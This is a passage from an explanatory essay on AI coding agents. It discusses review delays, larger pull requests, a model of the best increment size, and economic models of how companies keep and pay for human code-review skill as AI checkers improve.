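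A longer wait doesn't necessarily mean more work, though, because a pull request can wait ten days and then take somebody 20 minutes to read. AI reviewers may account for most of the 35% rise in comments, which otherwise looks like better evidence of extra effort. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that AI agents left 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% includes those, and if the companies had no AI reviewers before, then people now leave only about 4% more comments per pull request (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.035). The rise in the number of people reviewing is stronger evidence of extra effort, and so is the near doubling of requests for changes, which Infobae attributes to human reviewers.

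Reviewers could be sending more code back because it is worse, because each pull request contains more of it, or because they are more suspicious of code from an agent. If the code is worse, the delay prevents some defects. Reviewers might be wasting part of the time if suspicion is the reason.

Chen and Stratton measured completed work in tickets, the entries for tasks and features in systems such as Jira. They also found no change in the size or complexity of those tasks, so companies don't appear to be finishing bigger tasks instead of more of them. "No significant change" could still include a small rise in completed work, hidden by the variation between companies. Some of the extra code could also go into work that nobody opens a ticket for, such as better tests. By the end of the period, 95% of the companies had adopted agents, so there are few companies without them to compare against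 in the most recent months, when agents were strongest. Infobae reports that many companies were still working out how to use them.

An earlier version of the study, with 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, also found no significant rise in features shipped. When Jellyfish presented that version, it said pull requests were moving faster in its own data. Chen and Stratton later found the opposite for agents. The spread of agents in the meantime might explain the difference, since an autocomplete user still writes and knows most of the code in a pull request. But Jellyfish was describing its general impressions of its customers' data, and the two statements may be based on different measures.

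### Larger pull requests

Another vendor's data suggest that the size of the changes is part of the problem. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites a 2025 report by Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. The report compares teams that use a lot of AI with others. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* gives these differences for the heavy users:

- They completed 21% more tasks.
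- They merged 98% more pull requests.
- Their average pull request was 154% larger.
- Their review time was 91% longer.
- They had 9% more bugs.

Twice as many pull requests, averaging two and a half times the size, would mean about five times as much changed code for 21% more tasks. AI alone is unlikely to explain that ratio. Teams that adopt AI early probably differ from the rest in other ways, and a few very large pull requests can inflate an average. Faros AI found that whole organisations showed no measurable improvement in how often they released software, how quickly changes reached users or how often changes failed.

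Dubach reports that DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, links AI adoption to higher delivery throughput but also to greater instability, meaning that more changes cause trouble after release. Larger changes would explain both, because a team that puts more into each change gets more done but has more that can go wrong. If so, going back to small changes could reduce the instability while keeping some of the throughput. A survey can't establish that, since teams with unstable systems might have other reasons to adopt AI.

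### The best size for an increment

For each increment, the programmer has to write a prompt, agree on a check, wait for the agent and run the test. These steps take the same time whatever the increment's size, so they take up the day if increments are too small. The programmer can use a simple model to find a size that avoids this without making the reading take up the day instead.

Suppose a feature has *L* lines and the programmer divides it into increments of *s* lines, so there are *L*/*s* of them. Each has a fixed cost of *f* minutes. Reading an increment takes *ks*² minutes, where *k* is a small constant. The square expresses the idea that the reader has to consider how the lines affect each other, and the number of pairs of lines grows roughly with the square of the size. Then

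total time = (*L*/*s*) × (*f* + *ks*²) = *Lf*/*s* + *kLs*

The first part falls as increments get larger, and the second part rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−*Lf*/*s*² + *kL* = 0, so *s* = √(*f*/*k*)

The best increment size does not depend on the length of the feature. If *f* and *k* stay the same, a programmer should use the same size of increment for a 600-line feature as for a 6,000-line one.

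For the discount feature, *L* is 600. If *f* is 3 minutes and *k* is 0.0003, the best size is √(3 / 0.0003) = √10,000, or 100 lines.

| Lines per increment | Increments | Fixed costs | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 180 min | 2 min | 182 min |
| 50 | 12 | 36 min | 9 min | 45 min |
| 100 | 6 | 18 min | 18 min | 36 min |
| 200 | 3 | 9 min | 36 min | 45 min |
| 600 | 1 | 3 min | 108 min | 111 min |

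Both inputs are invented, and no study has measured them. The answer matches the 100 lines in Google's guide only because the inputs are convenient round numbers. A more useful result than the 100 is that halving or doubling the best size adds only a quarter to the total time, whatever the values of *f* and *k*, so a programmer doesn't need to get the size exactly right. Very small increments are the worst choice in the table, even worse than one-shot generation.

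The comparison between increments and one-shot generation is much more sensitive to the inputs. If *k* were ten times smaller, the best size would be about 316 lines. Two 300-line increments would then take 11.4 minutes and one 600-line piece would take 13.8, so splitting the feature would save only 2.4 minutes. If *f* were 12 minutes, perhaps because the agent is slow and the programmer loses track while waiting, the best size would be 200 lines. A programmer who knows the codebase well presumably has a lower *k* than a newcomer and can work in larger increments.

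Two additions make the model more realistic. The first is a fixed reading time for each line, whatever the increment size. At 3 seconds a line, this adds 30 minutes to every row of the table. The best increment size is still 100 lines, but one-shot generation now takes about twice as long as 100-line increments (141 minutes against 66) instead of three times as long.

Rereading after corrections, however, favors smaller increments. Three corrections, each followed by a full rereading, add 324 minutes of reading with one-shot generation and 9 minutes with 100-line increments. The best increment size then falls to about 75 lines.

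The weakest assumption is the one behind the square. If reading slows down because lines interact, dividing the code into six parts doesn't remove the interactions between the parts. The model just leaves out the time needed to check them. The discount code that a customer uses up on a €20 order is one such interaction, split between increments 4 and 5. A programmer who checked every possible interaction at the end would still need the 108 minutes. In the table, the best increments are 75 minutes faster than one-shot generation, so they remain faster only if a final reading of the combined diff takes less than 75 minutes. That is enough time to look for rules that use the same information, but not to study everything again.

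Actual review times don't grow with the square of a change's size either. In the Faros AI data, pull requests were 2.54 times as large, so each should have taken about 6.5 times as long to review if most of that time goes to reading. Review time was only 1.91 times as long. The square may be wrong, with large changes easier to read than the model assumes. Or reviewers may be skimming them, which would give someone who approves 600 lines in ten minutes a misleadingly low *k*. Skimming would also fit Baum and colleagues' finding that people miss a larger share of the defects in larger changes.

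*k* is therefore useful only if it measures the time people need to reach a given review quality. An experiment could plant defects in changes of 50, 100, 200 and 400 lines, assign them to reviewers at random and record when each reviewer finds each defect. This would show how long it takes to find, say, 70% of the defects at each size. If that time rises in proportion to size, the model no longer gives a reason to split changes. If many reviewers never reach 70% on the largest changes, the main harm of size is missed defects, which a formula that counts only minutes can't capture. The fixed overhead *f* is easier to measure, because a session log can record the time between accepting one increment and opening the diff of the next.

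Each review by a colleague also adds a fixed amount of time, most of it waiting. If the programmer starts each of the six increments only after a colleague has merged the previous one, and each takes the 10.48 days that Chen and Stratton found, the discount feature would take about 63 days. Small pull requests may well get through faster than average, but not six times faster if the delay comes from the length of the queue. Unless reviews are quick, programmers are better off checking each increment themselves as soon as the agent finishes it, continuing to work, and giving the colleague all six changes together as a stack.

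## Keeping and paying for the ability to review

People gain the knowledge they need to review code through practice and lose it through disuse, so a company's verification capacity next year depends partly on what its programmers do this year. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models future capacity as what remains of today's capacity plus what practice and training add once they take effect.

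People lose general skill mainly by forgetting it, but they also lose comprehension when the code changes. If an agent rewrites the shop's refund function in March, a programmer who understood it in February knows only the old version. This knowledge goes out of date sooner when agents change more of the code.

Most of the evidence on whether skills fade with disuse comes from outside programming. After clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists serious objections to interpreting this as lost skill. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly. Pilots who rely on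 automation keep most of their manual control skills but lose some of their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next, which is closer to a code reviewer's work than manual control is.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the skills needed to oversee them. However, this is a position paper, and the experiments on programmers found weaker learning within a single session but did not measure skill loss over years.

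### Why a company might invest too little

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI now generates about three quarters of new code at Google, and that engineers approve it. The paper models a company deciding how much of such work to route through a person.

In the model, the worker's skill *s* is below the AI's level *α*. The AI fails with probability *π*, and the worker then does the job alone. The company chooses an engagement level *h* between 0 (the AI does everything) and 1. Engagement lowers today's output, because the AI does the work better, but it affects the worker's skill in the next period:

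change in skill = (1 − *π*) × [*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*] × (*α* − *s*)

Here *φ* is the rate of learning and *γ* the rate of erosion. Skill stays constant when the term in square brackets is zero, which gives *h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*). With *φ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.3, as in one of the paper's illustrations, a worker whose AI fails 45% of the time keeps their skill at an engagement of 57%. If the AI fails only 5% of the time, the worker needs an engagement of 92%. A more reliable AI leaves fewer failures to learn from, so the company has to create more of the practice itself.

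Whether the company will pay for that practice takes one more step. For each point of the skill gap, a unit of engagement costs *δ* in output now and builds *φπ*₁ + *γ* in skill. The company uses the extra skill only if the AI fails in the next period, with probability *π*₂, and it discounts next period's revenue by a factor *β*. Investing can therefore pay only if

*β* × *π*₂ × (*φπ*₁ + *γ*) > *δ*

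With the illustration's other values (*β* = 0.95, *π*₁ = 0.45 and *δ* = 0.05), a company would pay to keep skill only if *π*₂ is above 10%. If it expects the AI to be more reliable than that, it would spend nothing on keeping skill, even before counting skilled people's higher wages.

This makes sense for the company, but it is too little investment when other people bear part of the harm from bad code or when another employer gets the benefit of training. On the second point, Gary Becker argued in 1962 that a company can't recover the cost of teaching a fully portable skill, because the trained worker can leave for any employer who pays what the skill is worth. Singh and colleagues find that this problem reduces engagement when workers care little about what a job teaches them. If workers care a lot, companies may compete by offering jobs that teach more, and may then invest most in people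 who are already skilled.

Becker's argument fits general skill better than comprehension of a company's own code, because that comprehension is of little use to another employer. The company therefore has less reason to fear that a rival will hire its reviewers for that knowledge, but it still has to rebuild the knowledge if they leave for any other reason.

### When a better checker leaves weaker reviewers

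In Gan and Gan's model, people and an automatic checker examine the same work. The organisation adds together the evidence from both and may raise a false alarm on 5% of correct work. The checker sometimes stops working, for example because the service is down or the software has changed in a way the checker can't handle.

Expertise adds less to error detection when a good checker is in use, and with a very strong checker it is hardly worth paying for. Without a checker, one unit of expertise, as the paper measures it, raises the share of errors an untrained person detects from 13% to 30%. With the weakest of three checkers, the same unit raises the share that the person and checker detect together from 47% to 59%. With the strongest, it raises that share from 99.1% to 99.4%.

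The organisation in the model foresees all this and chooses the training and practice that minimise its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors. After a long period without interruptions, it ends up here:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with the checker | When the checker first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
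| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results are simulated, and the size of the drop depends on invented values for costs, forgetting and interruptions. The strongest checker is still the best choice on average. Over a long history that includes interruptions, the organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% with the weakest. Its weakness is during interruptions, which matter more if errors are more common then. For instance, a large redesign of the shop's code could make an AI reviewer less reliable and introduce defects at the same time.

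An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less expertise. If it bears 30% of the harm, with the middle checker, its detection rate at the start of an interruption falls from 50% to 23%.

An organisation that plans to retrain reviewers after the checker fails still needs enough review capability to last until the training takes effect. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to help. To have the minimum capability of 1 in the last period before the training takes effect, the organisation must have 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, on the day the checker fails, which is 37% above the minimum.

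The main result depends on people and checkers being substitutes. Some tools make experts more valuable, for example by pointing out an odd dependency that only an expert can interpret. Better tools of that kind would strengthen the case for training. The reserve of experts also helps only after somebody notices that the checker has failed, which may not happen if an AI reviewer silently misses a whole class of defects.

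Other professions require a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest that reviewers likewise do a minimum amount of unaided work, take regular tests on cases with known answers, and get supervised practice if they fall short.

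### Where new reviewers come from

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat checking as the scarce input of a whole economy. As AI makes execution cheap, output depends increasingly on how much of it people can verify, an idea that fits the low elasticity Demirer and colleagues estimated for software. In the model, the cost of verifying a task is

wage × feedback delay / expertise

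The delay lasts until it becomes clear whether the work is correct, because the person who approved it remains responsible until then. A compiler error appears at once, while the refund problem might go unnoticed until the shop does its annual accounts. Expertise shortens the effective delay because an expert can foresee problems that would otherwise take months to appear. But experts also cost more, and if a reviewer has twice the expertise and earns two and a half times the wage, verification becomes 25% more expensive. If verification costs more than the company is willing to pay, the company has an incentive to release the work unchecked.

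Catalini and colleagues say that the limit is "verification bandwidth" rather than comprehension, because a person who can judge one agent's work can't judge a hundred agents' work at once. Knowing the code is one way to increase that bandwidth, though, because expertise reduces the time needed for each judgement in their formula.

People build expertise by doing routine work. A junior programmer who writes the €30 minimum by hand learns how the checkout works, and the company gets a feature. If an agent writes it, the company still gets the feature, but the junior misses that training. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". The company can train juniors with exercises or simulated projects instead, but it has to pay for hours that used to produce something it could sell. A company that hires only experienced reviewers avoids this cost as long as other companies keep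 training juniors.

This argument is theoretical, and its weak point is the assumption that expertise comes from routine execution. Juniors might learn as much from reviewing generated code or asking an assistant good questions. Participants who did this in the Trio experiment scored well, although they had chosen that approach themselves.

### Choosing reviews for what they teach

If reviewing builds knowledge, the review that catches the most defects today may not be the most valuable one. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, models this with an organisation that handles four cases per period. Each case needs three correct parts. In the shop, these might be changes to the checkout, payments and refunds. An AI produces every part, each part has its own specialist, and the organisation has time for one review per period.

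At the start, the AI gets each part wrong with probability 0.4, and a specialist who reviews a wrong part corrects it with probability 0.4. The first review works out like this:

1. The review saves a case only if the AI got this part wrong, the specialist corrects it, and the other two parts are right. The probability is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0576.
2. The review costs 0.0833 of a completed case, because the specialist has other work to do. On today's results alone, it loses 0.0257.
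3. A successful correction improves the AI for that part with probability 0.8, so the chance of an improvement is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. The AI's error rate for the part then falls from 0.4 to 0.25.
4. That improvement raises the number of cases completed without review from 4 × 0.6³ = 0.864 per period to 4 × 0.75 × 0.6² = 1.08. The expected gain is 0.128 × 0.216 = 0.0276 in every later period, so a single period is enough to cover the loss.
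5. The specialist also improves with probability 0.25, from correcting 40% of errors to correcting 65%. The next review of the same part would then save 0.0936 of a case if the AI hasn't improved, which is more than it costs.

Over 30 periods, the best policy that responds to what people and AIs have learned completes 10.85% more cases, after costs, than assigning reviews at random. A simple rule that assigns review to the part where the AI is least accurate, and chooses the more capable specialist in a tie, does almost as well.

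Two features of the model limit what a software team can learn from it. First, most of the benefit comes from teaching the AI. When the AI can't learn, adapting the schedule to what the specialists have learned adds less than 0.001 of a case over the best fixed schedule. Second, the specialists never forget, so a team can't tell from the model whether someone needs to be given reviews just to stay in practice. A team that applied the rule literally could make the shortage of juniors worse, because the rule always breaks ties in favor of the person who is already better.

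### Paying people to stay alert

A reviewer can have the necessary knowledge and still not use it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that paying reviewers to stay vigilant gets more expensive as AI gets more accurate, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a careful review costs the reviewer €10 worth of effort and catches 80% of wrong changes, while a careless one catches none. The company can't observe the effort, so it pays a bonus for every change that turns out to be correct. If the agent gets a share *p* of changes wrong, care raises the chance of a bonus by 0.8*p*. The bonus therefore has to be at least 10/(0.8*p*):

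| Changes the agent gets wrong | Smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 20% | €62.50 |
| 2% | €625 |
| 0.2% | €6,250 |

The company makes this payment for nearly every change, because when the agent is accurate, even a careless reviewer receives it. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company in this position may reasonably delay adopting the AI, accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

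*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves more generally that any payment that depends only on the accuracy of the results has to grow without limit as *p* approaches zero. It proposes planting errors. If the company puts a known defect into 5% of changes and pays only for catching those, the bonus has to be 10/(0.05 × 0.8) = €250. A careful reviewer then earns an average of €10 per change, however accurate the agent is. Before releasing the code, the company would have to remove any planted defects that reviewers missed.

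These models assume that people respond only to money and that the company can't fine them. Programmers mostly earn salaries and care what their colleagues think, so bonuses of €6,250 are unlikely in practice. But the underlying tendency seems real. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI makes a confident prediction.

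Planted defects could also measure how well people still review, as Gan and Gan propose, but only for the kinds of defect that somebody thought to plant. Better incentives may be enough if reviewers can still find defects but have stopped trying, while reviewers who no longer know how need practice.

### What testable increments add

With testable increments, the programmer may catch a defect today and may also know the code better when the next change arrives. If the programmer learns nothing from them, only the benefit to today's review can justify the extra prompting and waiting.

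*The Institutional Window (2026)* extends Singh and colleagues' formula in a way that helps here. In the original, people learn only when the AI fails. The extension lets them also learn from checking correct output, at a fraction *κ* of the rate, so the engagement that keeps skill constant becomes *γ*/(*φπ* + *κφ*(1 − *π*) + *γ*). With the same values as before:

| What checking correct output teaches | Engagement needed if the AI fails 45% of the time | If it fails 5% of the time |
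|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*κ* = 0) | 57% | 92% |
| Half as much as a failure (*κ* = 0.5) | 45% | 53% |
| As much as a failure (*κ* = 1) | 38% | 38% |

Accepting six increments because their tests pass probably belongs near the top row. A reviewer who writes down what should happen to an order at midnight, and then finds the line that decides it, should learn something even if the code is correct. No study appears to have measured *κ* for programmers, although it largely determines whether people can stay competent while working with very reliable agents.

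Whether the increments are worthwhile also depends on how long the knowledge lasts. Suppose the six increments take 15 minutes longer than one-shot generation and catch no additional defects, but the programmer learns enough to save 5 minutes on each later change to the checkout if they forget nothing. If a share *q* of that knowledge survives from each change to the next, the total saving is 5(*q* + *q*² + *q*³ + …) = 5*q*/(1 − *q*) minutes. That is 45 minutes when *q* is 0.9 and 5 minutes when it is 0.5, and the increments break even at 0.75. They are therefore more worthwhile for code that the same person will work on repeatedly than for a script that nobody will open again or a module that agents rewrite every month.

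Working in small increments may also make careful review easier. Cachon points out in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will help. If short diffs halve the effort of a careful review, they halve every bonus in the table above. But the bonus still grows tenfold each time the agent's error rate falls tenfold.

### If people no longer need to know the code

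All these investments could be wasted. If automatic review and machine-checked proofs keep improving, knowledge of source code may lose its value, as knowledge of machine code has. Few programmers read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, and most companies see no reason to pay for that skill.

There is a good case for this view. Earlier tools often did not do the damage people feared. For example, Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the best checker and the least expertise misses the fewest errors overall. Gan and Gan also accept that an organisation may need no human reserve if a second automatic checker works independently of the first, or if the organisation can safely wait until the checker is back. For example, an online shop can usually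 postpone a discount feature for a day.

More accurate AI can still produce more errors in total, because the volume of changes can grow faster than the error rate falls (Naito, 2026, *Flow-by-Flow*). If agents produce 1,000 changes with 2% wrong instead of 100 with 10% wrong, the number of wrong changes doubles from 10 to 20. Naito excludes work that a machine can check formally, so this concern applies to less code as proofs cover more of it.

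A stronger reply is that a compiler and an agent do different jobs. An agent asked for "10% off with a valid code" has to decide whether the discount covers shipping. A compiler only has to preserve that decision, which is already in the source code. Even with a flawless proof, somebody must judge whether the program does what the shop wants.

*The Contract Discovery Bottleneck (2026)* suggests letting the agent propose the specification and having a person or another system challenge it. For a password reset link, the agent might propose that the link works only once, expires after a set time and can't open a different account. Accepting these rules is a separate step from writing them, and three rules are much easier to question than the code that implements them.

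This reply shows only that somebody has to know what the shop should do, such as making sure nobody profits from a return. That person may not need to know how the code does it. A good agent might even ask about returns first, but it can't work out from the code alone whether a customer who returns a discounted order should get their one-time discount code back, because that depends on what the owner wants.

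Knowledge of the code itself will probably stay valuable longest where nobody has written down what the program should do. In an old system, the code may be the only record of hundreds of decisions about how the program should behave. Someone who doesn't know those decisions can approve a new specification that leaves out a rule customers rely on.
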